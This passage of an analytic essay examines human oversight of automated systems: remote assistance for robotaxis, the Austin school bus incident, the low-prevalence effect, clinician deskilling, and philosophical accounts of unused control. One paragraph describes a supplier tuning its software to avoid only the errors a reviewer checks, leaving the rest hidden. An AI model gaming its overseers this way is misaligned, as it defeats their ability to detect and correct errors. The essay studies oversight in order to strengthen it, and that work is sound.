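This figure, like the benefits officer's 2.4 minutes per claim, is calculated as if every worker were busy throughout every shift. The real figure must be lower, because workers wait for requests and the 70 include a team that deals with collisions, police and towing.

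At an average of 12 miles an hour, a plausible speed in city traffic, a car takes 300 seconds to drive a mile. Waymo's workers could then attend to its cars for at most about 3.5 per cent of the time the cars are driving, so they could not supervise each car continuously. Waymo does not claim that they do, and describes them as answering requests, with no duty to watch for trouble.

The limit doesn't show how often the workers intervene. They could give more than 4 million answers a week, or about one per mile, if each took 10 seconds of a worker's time, and about 700,000 if each took a minute. The number of requests could be even higher, because requests that the car resolves by itself may take no human time.

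The reported rate of human intervention at Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, depended heavily on what was counted. In November 2023, The New York Times reported that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive, replied that the cars opened requests for help that often, but resolved many of them before a person looked. He said the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time.

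At 12 miles an hour, 2 to 4 per cent of the time is 6 to 12 seconds per mile. Waymo's limit of 10.6 seconds falls inside that range, so we can't tell from its staffing figures whether its cars need less help than Cruise's did three years ago. They may well need far less, but confirming that would require the figures Waymo withheld.

### The school bus in Austin

The number of requests also doesn't show whether the advice was right. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from a federal investigation of a case in which it was wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions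 to wait. The car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. It did not hit anyone.

The car stopped correctly, then set off again after a person gave it the wrong answer. A remote assistance log could record this as one request that a worker resolved within seconds. In the terms used for the benefits officer, it resembles a false override, because human input replaced a correct action with a wrong one.

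All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His report argues that the incident casts doubt on those assurances, and the safeguard did fail at least once. It may be weakest for questions like whether a bus's signals are active. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but a car that is unsure about the signals has less evidence for rejecting a wrong answer.

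In his report, Markey also asks whether the worker lacked a US driving licence or had a slow connection. Neither explanation is likely, because the worker was in Michigan. Waymo's workers without US licences are in the Philippines, and the typical one-way delay in Michigan is about 150 milliseconds. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

Remote advice does not explain all of these school bus violations, and Waymo's software was already under investigation. The company had recalled its cars in December 2025 to correct how they behaved around school buses. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the federal road-safety regulator began reviewing whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars.

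Markey has asked the same regulator to investigate remote assistance across the industry, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey has also announced legislation that would set standards for remote workers and require companies to report on how they use them. These reports would be much more informative if they included the workers' wrong answers as well as the requests for help. Waymo already scores its workers on correctness, and Tesla checks a random sample of requests to see whether its staff took the right action, but neither company gave Markey the results.

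## What does a falling intervention rate show?

Waymo attributes the fall in its cars' requests for help to better software, and Anthropic's coding agent got better at its staff's hardest tasks while the staff intervened less. The natural explanation for a falling intervention rate is that the machine has improved, but there are at least five others.

Suppose the benefits officer's override rate falls from 9 to 2 per cent over two years. Each explanation for the fall makes a different prediction that her office could check.

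| Explanation | What else the office should find if it is true |
|---|---|
| The machine improved | A second reviewer finds fewer errors in a random sample of recommendations. The new software also gets more of the old claims right. |
| She stopped looking | She spends less time on each claim and opens fewer documents. She misses planted errors, but still does well on claims that come without a recommendation. |
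| She lost skill | She does worse than before on claims without a recommendation, even when she takes her time. |
| Objecting became costly | She privately disagrees more often than she overrides. The fall began with a new rule, target or manager. |
| The cases became easier | Her override rate for each type of claim is the same as before. |
| The definition changed | The rate drops on the date of the change. Recounting the old records under the new definition removes the drop. |

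Testing whether the cases or the definition changed often requires only old records. If a reviewer overrides 1 per cent of simple claims and 9 per cent of complicated ones, and the share of simple claims rises from half to nine tenths, her overall rate falls from 5 to 1.8 per cent even though she treats each type of claim as before.

A reviewer's override rate can fall because the machine has improved or because she is under pressure not to object. Checking whether her overrides were right helps to tell which. Suppose she catches 80 per cent of errors and wrongly overrides 1 per cent of correct recommendations. If the machine's error rate falls from 10 to 1 per cent and those two rates stay the same, her override rate falls from 8.9 to 1.8 per cent. The share of her overrides that are right falls from 90 to 45 per cent, because there are fewer errors to find. Pressure raises that share, because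 she overrides only when she is very sure.

### A better machine with a worse reviewer

Several of these changes can happen together. In the next example, the machine improves, the reviewers get worse, and the office takes on ten times as many claims. The example leaves out cases where reviewers override correct recommendations.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Machine error rate | 10% | 1% |
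| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 30% |
| Errors overridden | 80 (8% of claims) | 30 (0.3% of claims) |
| Errors missed | 20 (2% of claims) | 70 (0.7% of claims) |

The override rate falls to about a twenty-seventh of its old level. The better machine accounts for a factor of 10 and the weaker reviewers for a factor of 2.7, so a manager who credits the software for the drop is mostly right. Each claimant's chance of an uncorrected error has also fallen, from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 140.

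But the office now leaves 70 errors uncorrected, up from 20. If its reviewers still caught 80 per cent of errors, it would leave only 20 uncorrected, even with the larger caseload. The growth in claims may have caused the decline in reviewing. An officer with ten times as many claims and the same hours would have 14 seconds per claim instead of 2.4 minutes.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

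Psychologists would also expect a lower catch rate when errors become rare because, as mentioned earlier, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in their experiment missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Later experiments found the same effect for driving hazards, baggage scans and medical images.

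Experts at work also seem to miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1 per cent of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers.

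Besides the number of cancers, the two settings differed in that the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study. But that should have made them less careful there, because no patient's treatment depended on it. They raised false alarms on 20 per cent of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27 per cent in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. These rates imply a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. The radiologists were less ready to report a cancer when cancers were rare, and may also have been less able to tell which cases had one.

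Someone reviewing an accurate machine's output is looking for its errors, which can become rare even if the targets it searches for are common. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having people search images for a letter T among similar shapes, while a simulated AI drew a box around whatever it identified as a T. The researchers varied the AI's accuracy from 50 to 95 per cent but kept the share of images with a T at 60 per cent. People were less likely to notice the AI's errors when it was very accurate. They were much worse at finding a T that the AI had missed than at rejecting a wrong box, probably because a box showed them where to look.

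An overall error rate can also hide much rarer kinds of error. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. If a machine is wrong in 1 per cent of cases but in ten different ways, each kind of error may occur in only about 0.1 per cent of cases, about as rarely as the items players mostly missed.

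The effect is hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list remedies that failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Adding images that contained known targets worked better in their own experiments. People then found more of the real targets, apparently because targets seemed more common. But the improvement was largely limited to targets that resembled the added ones, so planting misplaced commas in benefit claims might not help an officer notice a protected address.

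Time spent watching is a separate problem. In a vigilance task, someone monitors a display for brief, infrequent signals and typically detects fewer as the session goes on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes this from screening, where the image stays in view until the reader moves on. A safety driver has a vigilance task because a danger may pass while she looks away, but the benefits officer can reread a file. Yet Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, when each prompt remained until they answered it. Performance may therefore decline over time even when nothing disappears from view.

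This evidence does not establish the 30 per cent catch rate in the example, and an office would have to measure its own. In the mammogram study, radiologists caught 88 per cent of cancers when cancers were common and 70 per cent when they were rare, a much smaller drop than the example's fall from 80 to 30 per cent.

### Do people lose the skill?

Lost skill is harder to reverse than inattention because it requires retraining. The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without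 AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the change and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterward. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

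The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Their workload, including examinations with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 examinations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that fatigue or haste could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

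Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The patients also differed between the two periods. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but patients from the waiting list may have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

The results with AI are another reason for caution. During the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients when using AI, which was also below their earlier rate of 28.4 per cent without it. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the drop was real, the doctors may have become worse even with help, but a heavier workload or lower-risk patients would also reduce detection rates both with and without AI.

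A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before they had AI and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. The confidence interval includes a modest decline but excludes one as large as the Polish study's. The seven less experienced doctors did better with AI and showed no significant gain or loss after it was removed.

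Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after the AI is removed. A temporary loss would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. The studies also used different measures, and the Norwegian one excluded the smallest polyps.

Some loss of unaided skill may be acceptable if the AI reliably does that part of the work. In a letter that shares the Polish study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" and argue that it becomes unsafe only if doctors can no longer cope when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend that hospitals separately measure performance with and without AI. In a reply, three of the researchers behind the Polish study describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous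 trials.

### Would the rate rise again if the system got worse?

A low override rate is less worrying if it would climb again when the machine began to fail. In the worked example, suppose a faulty update raises the machine's error rate back to 10 per cent and the reviewers still catch 30 per cent of errors. Their override rate rises from 0.3 to 3 per cent, which anyone monitoring it should notice. But they miss 700 errors in the next 10,000 claims, compared with the 200 they would have missed at their old catch rate.

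In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) degraded an AI system to see how people would respond. Their 48 participants, whom they call physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but its recommendations were right for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the second ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

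Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Afterward, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation, so they had their own answer to check it against. This showed no sign of protecting them as the AI got worse. Their first answers did not become significantly less accurate, but in the last block their final answers were right only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for people who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance.

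Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants who decided first could lose accuracy there only by giving up correct answers. Their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that when a system with a reported accuracy of 96 per cent kept disagreeing with them, participants concluded that they were the ones making mistakes. People in the datasets that Berger and colleagues combined were much more willing to keep their first answers, so deciding first may help only when people have good reason to trust themselves.

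The override rate did rise, however. Participants overrode 58 per cent of recommendations in the last block, where every correct answer was an override. Their accuracy in the first block implies that they overrode at most 29 per cent there. A hospital monitoring the rate would have seen it at least double, even though most participants noticed nothing. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual doctors to detect a malfunction.

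This is encouraging, but the AI had gone from nearly always right to always wrong within 40 recordings. A smaller or slower decline would change the count less. The participants also had no other patients, time pressure or clinical information, and they all saw the four levels of reliability in the same order. The last block is harder to interpret because the mismatched pictures, and not only the wrong recommendations, could have affected the answers.

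### When a falling rate is good news

In the worked example, the machine improves so much that a smaller share of claims end in an uncorrected error even if reviewers miss every error. With careful reviewers, that share was originally 2 per cent. Once the machine is wrong on only 1 per cent of claims, the share would be half the earlier rate even if reviewers caught nothing.

Fewer interventions can also mean fewer harmful ones. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, participants were right 81 per cent of the time with an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. A reviewer who intervenes less as the AI improves can spend the time she saves on difficult cases.

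To show that its falling intervention rate is a good sign, an office would first need a second reviewer to check random samples of recommendations from both periods, using the same definition of an error and a similar mix of claims. This would show whether the machine had improved. The office would also need to know how many errors went uncorrected and how serious they were, because a machine that stops making small mistakes may still make ones that cause people to lose their homes.

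The reviewers' catch rate matters most if the machine might get worse again, but it is harder to measure when errors are rare. If the machine is wrong in 1 per cent of claims, the office will find about ten errors by rechecking 1,000 claims. If the reviewers caught three of those, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Finding 100 natural errors would mean rechecking about 10,000 claims. The office could instead plant 100 known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

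## Can someone who almost never intervenes still be in control?

An office that keeps a supervisor in case its software gets worse may find that she corrects nothing for months. Philosophers and political scientists studied people in this position long before anyone supervised software, including monarchs who never veto a law and legislatures that rarely discipline an agency. We can use their work to distinguish exercised control, which shows in actual interventions, from dispositional control, which means being able and ready to intervene whether or not one ever does. A lifeguard who has not entered the water all summer has exercised no control, but her presence may still have made the swimmers safer.

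An override rate measures only exercised control. If the benefits officer changes none of 1,000 recommendations, she may have had dispositional control over all of them or over none.

### Having a power and using it

A count of zero overrides does not show that a supervisor lacks control. Concluding that it does is an example of what the philosopher Anthony Kenny and the political theorist Peter Morriss call the "exercise fallacy", the mistake of treating a power as nothing more than its use. Someone who speaks Polish still has that ability when she is silent.

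The "vehicle fallacy" confuses a power with whatever makes it possible. In Kenny's example, whisky can make people drunk because it contains alcohol, but the alcohol is not itself the power to make people drunk. A company commits this fallacy when it offers an override button as proof of human control, because the person beside the button may not know when to press it.

Morriss (1987), in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, also separates ability from what he calls "ableness", meaning what a person can do in her actual circumstances. A healthy person with no food has the ability to eat but can't eat now. The benefits officer may have the ability to work out that an empty address field belongs to someone with a protected address, but be unable to do it in 2.4 minutes. Training improves her ability, but her office also has to give her the time and documents to use it.

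Lukes (2021), in *Power*, describes power as a dispositional concept, made up of conditional statements about what would happen in a range of circumstances. For the officer, one such conditional might be that if the software refused a claim because of a misplaced comma, she would open the bank statement and grant the claim. A month without overrides does not show whether she would do this.

Lukes also argues that people can exercise power by doing nothing, if they could have acted and acting would have had definite consequences. They need not know what their inaction causes, as long as they could have found out. In his view, a drug company exercises power over the public when it sells a dangerous medicine without checking its effects, but cigarette companies did not exercise such power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful.

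By this standard, an officer who signs a wrong refusal without reading it has used her power carelessly if the mistake was in a file she could have opened. A second officer who signs the same refusal, but whose screen shows only the software's conclusion and who has no way to learn more, has exercised no power over the mistake. Only the first officer could fairly be asked why she didn't look, but both would have the same override count.

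### Interveners who never have to act

A well-known example of unused control comes from the debate about free will. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, imagines that a man called Black wants Jones to do something, but would rather not reveal his involvement. Black waits until Jones is about to decide. If he sees that Jones is going to choose differently, he will force the choice with a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Jones chooses what Black wanted for his own reasons, so Black does nothing.

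Frankfurt used the example to argue against the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black there, because Black's presence did not affect what he did.

In Frankfurt's example, Black can guarantee what Jones does without ever intervening. A supervisor could have the same control over software, and a perfect supervisor of a machine that makes no mistakes would never override it. But Black can guarantee the result only because Frankfurt assumes three things, any of which a real supervisor may lack. Black is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to do, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one of the choices. He also wants to intervene if necessary, and he has a method that works in time.

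The example also shows that guaranteeing a result is different from producing it. Jones performed the act, and Black only made sure that it would happen. Likewise, a supervisor who never steps in can't take credit for the machine's good decisions, though she may give us a reason to expect good results to continue.

Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, explains this contribution with a ball that rolls in a straight line between two rows of posts. The ball never touches them, so they do not explain why it rolls straight, but they do explain why it would stay on course if something knocked it. Pettit calls the posts "standby" causes and says they account for a pattern's resilience, as distinct from its origin or continuation.

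His own subject was self-interest. People mostly follow habit and custom without calculating what they gain, but he thinks they start to calculate when following custom is about to seriously harm their interests. Self-interest then has "virtual" control over their behaviour, provided that something alerts them when the behaviour goes against their interests and that they respond. He says that whether they do is an empirical matter.

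On this account, a supervisor can have control even if she approves routine cases out of habit. Pettit quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who thought a habitual action could still be rational if conscious reasoning would override the habit as soon as it stopped serving the person's aims. Similarly, the officer can sign ordinary grants almost automatically and still be in control, as long as something reliably interrupts her when a recommendation is wrong.

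Pettit lists signals such as an unfamiliar situation, a kind of situation that has gone badly before, and a gradual drift in one's own behaviour. A wrong recommendation that looks like all the others gives no such signal. Most participants in the heart-sound trial would have needed a clearer signal to notice that the AI was failing.

Virtual control also comes in degrees. If the posts stand far apart, the ball can drift a long way before they stop it, and Pettit allows that people differ in how much they tolerate before they react. An officer might let an error of a few pounds pass but stop one that would make a family lose its home, which may be a sensible use of her time.

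In *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, Hindriks (2021) criticizes Pettit's theory on empirical grounds. He questions whether rules and self-interest have such separate roles, with rules explaining why social patterns persist and self-interest explaining why they are resilient. The dispute concerns human institutions and doesn't affect the example of the ball. But it is a reminder that someone has to show that a standby cause exists, since a company can easily say that its reviewer would have stepped in.

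### Responsible for an outcome she could not change

Frankfurt's example led the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza to distinguish two kinds of control. They describe a learner, Sally, who steers right in a driving-school car with dual controls. If she had tried to turn left, the instructor would have used the second set to turn the car right. Sally guides the car but can't make it go anywhere else, so she has what they call guidance control but not regulative control, which requires real access to alternatives. Fischer (1999), in *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, describes this as controlling one's behaviour without having control over it.

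Fischer (2006) argues in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* that moral responsibility requires only guidance control. To have guidance control, a person must act from a way of deciding that she has made her own and that responds to reasons. This means that in a suitable range of situations, she would have recognised good reasons to act differently and acted on some of them.

Whether a supervisor is in control can depend on whether we use this theory or Pettit's. Suppose three officers each approve every recommendation for a month. The first reads every claim and has a working override button. The second reads every claim just as carefully, but a software fault has disabled her button and she doesn't know. The third has a working button but reads nothing.

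| Officer | Is she responsible for her approvals? | Would she correct a wrong recommendation? | Could she change an outcome if she chose to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every claim, button works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reads every claim, button broken | Yes | No | No |
| Reads nothing, button works | Yes | No | Yes |

Guidance control is enough for a "yes" in the first column. The officer with the broken button is as responsible as Jones because she approved each claim for good reasons of her own. The officer who reads nothing is also responsible, because she chose to sign the claims without reading them and could have responded to reasons not to. Virtual control requires a "yes" in the middle column, and only the officer who reads the claims and has a working button gets one.

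Critics of Frankfurt's example object that Jones still has a tiny alternative, since he could have shown the sign that would make Black act. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* gives the reply that this "flicker" is at most a precursor to a decision, too slight to be the basis of responsibility. In an office, though, a flicker could be useful, because if the officer presses the broken button and the software records the attempt, her manager can learn that she disagreed and that the button does not work.

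Guidance control is also too weak a standard for a safeguard. Fischer sets a lower bar for acting on reasons than for recognising them. An officer who recognises many bad refusals, but would act on them only if a newspaper were investigating, may have enough guidance control for others to blame her, even though her catch rate would be close to zero. The theory identifies people who are answerable for what they do, but a claimant who wants his refusal corrected needs someone who would correct it.

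The last column of the table comes closer to political philosophy's idea of power. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) argues that a person dominates someone else if she can interfere in his choices more or less at will, even if she never does. In his example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets him say what he likes. The worker speaks only with the employer's permission, and the employer's will is "ultimately in charge". In *Just Freedom*, a review of an earlier book by Pettit, Shand (2014) compares this situation to a horse on a free rein, whose rider can take up the reins at any moment.

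Pettit adds that the dominating person has to know about her power to interfere. Someone who doesn't realise that she has the means to interfere cannot, strictly speaking, do so. An officer who has never learned that the software allows overrides therefore has no power over its recommendations, even if the override button works.

Pettit is concerned with people's freedom, and being able to overrule a benefits program does not wrong the program. But his argument applies directly to the officer's position. If her manager can punish her for any override, and she approves a refusal she believes is wrong, then the manager controls her decision, even if he has never punished anyone. Former naviHealth staff described working under this kind of threat. Asking only whether the officer controlled the program would miss the manager's control over her.

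Someone who can interfere at will may still be unable to correct mistakes, just as someone who can turn a safe's dial but doesn't know the combination can open it only by luck. The officer who reads nothing could change any recommendation, but she would fix a wrong one only by luck because she can't tell which ones are wrong.

### When the threat of intervention is enough

A supervisor may also have no overrides because the supervised party adjusts in advance. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937) as the rule of anticipated reactions. An official who expects parliament to reject a proposal doesn't submit it, so the records show no conflict even though parliament's wishes determined what happened. Parliament's influence leaves less evidence when officials predict its reactions more accurately.

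Pettit cites Thomas Hobbes's remark that "reputation of power is power". Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) gives an example from two neighbouring cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949. Gary, which depended on US Steel, did not pass one until 1962, although the company had hardly campaigned against it. Lukes treats Gary as a case where researchers can link a company's inaction to public silence about pollution.

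The people who build and configure software may want to avoid a supervisor's objections. Suppose the benefits officer always overturns refusals that rest on a single missing document. The supplier notices and changes the software to request the document first. Her overrides fall to zero because the software now does what she wanted. The same thing can happen without anyone planning it if the supplier regularly retrains the software on her corrections.

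Anticipation can also work against her, because a supplier that wants fewer overrides only has to avoid the mistakes she notices. If she never checks household income, the supplier has no reason to get it right, and the software's remaining errors may be mainly in the things she doesn't check. Her override count would then be zero partly because the supplier avoids the errors she would catch and partly because she misses the rest.

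Friedrich's rule is hard to test because agreement does not show who adapted to whom. Robert Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, imagines a senator who has no views and votes however he expects the majority to vote. If he guesses well, he is always on the winning side, and a researcher who measured influence by success would rank him among the most powerful members, even though the Senate influences him and not the other way around. An officer who always predicts the software's recommendation and enters it has a similarly perfect record of agreement.

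### Congress and its agencies

Political scientists faced this problem when they asked whether the US Congress controls the federal agencies it creates. By the 1970s, many thought it did not, because Congress seemed to be neglecting oversight. Committees held few oversight hearings, barely questioned the president's nominees, and approved agency budgets after a superficial look.

Barry Weingast and Mark Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, pointed out that Congress would rarely intervene if it had perfect control over agencies, just as it would if it had none. If agencies know that Congress can cut their budgets or block their leaders' careers, they will do what the relevant committee wants, and the committee will have no reason to hold hearings or punish anyone. The two explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same visible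 behaviour, so the amount of oversight can't show which is right.

Researchers have tested whether Congress controls an agency it rarely sanctions by looking at what happened when the overseers' preferences changed. A change in the committee's membership should affect the agency's work if the agency is anticipating the committee's reactions, even without hearings or sanctions, but should make no difference if the agency is ignoring Congress.

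Weingast and Moran tested this on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. They measured how liberal the members of its oversight subcommittees were, using a campaign group's ratings of their votes, and found that the mix of cases the commission pursued changed with these ratings. In 1979 and 1980, Congress attacked the commission for being too aggressive. Weingast and Moran argued that the commission had been doing what earlier subcommittee members wanted, and that less sympathetic members had then replaced them. Many observers thought instead that Congress had finally noticed an agency that was out of control.

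Terry Moe (1987), in *An Assessment of the Positive Theory of "Congressional Dominance"*, doubted both the theory and the test. He argued that Weingast and Moran explained why legislators might want control but said too little about how they would enforce it on an agency that knew more than they did and had its own aims. They also left out other influences on the FTC, whose revival began around 1970, after critical reports by Ralph Nader's consumer campaigners and the American Bar Association, and under chairmen chosen by President Nixon. If politics generally was moving in the same direction, the commission's work and the subcommittee's ratings could have changed together without one causing the other.

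Moe's criticism weakens the evidence about the FTC, but the design of the test is still useful. A benefits office could try it when a new officer with different standards takes over. If the supplier responds to the officer, its recommendations should start to change after it learns of her standards, before she has overridden many of them. To answer Moe, the office would need to compare these recommendations with those in offices that kept the same officer, since a change in the law could affect every office at once.

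In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz offered another reason why Congress seemed so inactive. They compared two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators themselves check a sample of an agency's work for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to inspect decisions, complain and go to court, and then respond to the complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer fire alarms because patrols waste time on decisions nobody minds, and because legislators get credit for helping people who complain.

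Fire alarms allow one supervisor to oversee far more decisions than she could read, so someone who seldom looks can still have some control. But they work only if the people affected can recognise a mistake and report it. Suppose the benefits software gets 100 claims wrong, refusing 60 people who should receive a benefit and granting it to 40 who should not. The 40 are unlikely to complain. If a third of the 60 do, the officer learns of 20 mistakes. Even if she handles every complaint perfectly, her catch rate is only 20 per cent.

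The people who don't complain may also be those most in need of help, such as claimants who are ill or can't read the letter. An office that relies on complaints therefore needs to check cases itself, at least occasionally, to find problems that nobody reported.

### Can an unused power disappear?

A bill passed by both houses of the British parliament becomes law only with the monarch's consent, called royal assent. Queen Anne was the last to refuse it, in March 1708, when her ministers advised her to block a bill to arm a militia in Scotland because a French invasion fleet was on its way. George V considered refusing a bill for Irish home rule shortly before the First World War, but assented in 1914.

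The law has not changed, so a monarch could still refuse assent. But most constitutional writers think that a monarch who did so on personal grounds would break a settled convention and cause a crisis. The king has a formal veto, but it is very doubtful that he has any real power to block a law. He is an example of a supervisor who takes part in every decision and overrides none because everyone, including him, understands that he must not.

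Richard Albert's *Constitutional Amendment by Constitutional Desuetude* (2014) examines how written constitutional powers lapse through disuse. In his account, a power lapses only if political actors knowingly leave it unused for a long time and publicly repudiate it. One of his examples is the Canadian federal government's power to strike down provincial laws. The power is still in the constitution, but the government last used it in 1943, and politicians now widely regard it as illegitimate.

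Albert's second requirement explains why long disuse doesn't destroy every power. In 1975, Sir John Kerr, Australia's governor-general and the monarch's representative, dismissed Prime Minister Gough Whitlam. No governor-general had ever done this, so the power had gone unused at the national level for 74 years. Many Australians were outraged, and some had thought the power no longer existed. But it was still real because people obeyed. Whitlam left office, and the civil service worked for his replacement.

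The same two requirements help to judge whether a supervisor who has not intervened for years is still in control. If she has had no reason to intervene, she may still have the power to do so. She has probably lost it if managers congratulate the office on its perfect agreement rate, describe overrides as errors, and have stopped telling new staff how to override the machine. If an officer in such an office does override it, a technician may assume that she pressed the wrong key and reverse the change.

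A person who rarely uses her power to intervene may also forget how to use it or lose the skill to judge when she should. And if a supplier has stopped expecting her to object, she has also lost any control that came from the supplier anticipating her objections, even though the override count is still zero.

### Control without a supervisor

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, moved the question from the supervisor to the whole system. Their subject was mainly autonomous weapons, and they built on Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control. They set two conditions:

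- Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- Tracing means that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person, in design or in use, who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold her responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires an override. A system could be under meaningful human control with nobody watching if it reliably behaved as people had reason to want and its designer understood it and answered for it. Putting a person at a stop button would not meet the conditions if she didn't understand the system, or if it kept responding to things that should not matter. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, try to turn the tracking condition into design requirements for cars that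 can switch between human and automated driving, such as those with Tesla's Autopilot. A driver who has to grab the wheel less than a second before a crash has her hands on the controls, but by then the car can't respond to her reasons.

The benefits software satisfies the tracking condition if its recommendation would change in response to relevant facts, such as a claimant's loss of income, but not in response to irrelevant ones. An office could check this without studying the officer.

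One weakness of the account as a guide to supervision is that it doesn't specify whose reasons a system should track, and people's reasons often conflict. An insurer may want shorter stays in nursing homes, while the patient wants to be able to dress herself before she leaves. A system that perfectly tracks the insurer's reasons could satisfy a careless reading of the condition, so someone has to decide whose reasons are relevant.

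Tracing may also let a distant designer satisfy the condition for everyone else. If one engineer at the supplier understands the software, an outcome may trace back to her even if the officer who signs the letter understands none of it. This may be a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't give the claimant anyone in the office who could notice that his case is different.

Tracking may also not be a form of control. Suppose the software follows human reasons perfectly but nobody could stop it or change it. People would get the results they want only while the software happened to produce them. Pettit denies that a worker is free when his freedom depends on his employer's goodwill, and similar reasoning suggests that people don't control a machine just because it behaves well. Defenders can answer that responsiveness has to hold across many possible situations, including ones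 where people change their minds. That answer is convincing only if a person's change of mind can affect what the machine does, which again requires someone who can intervene.

### Two officers with no overrides

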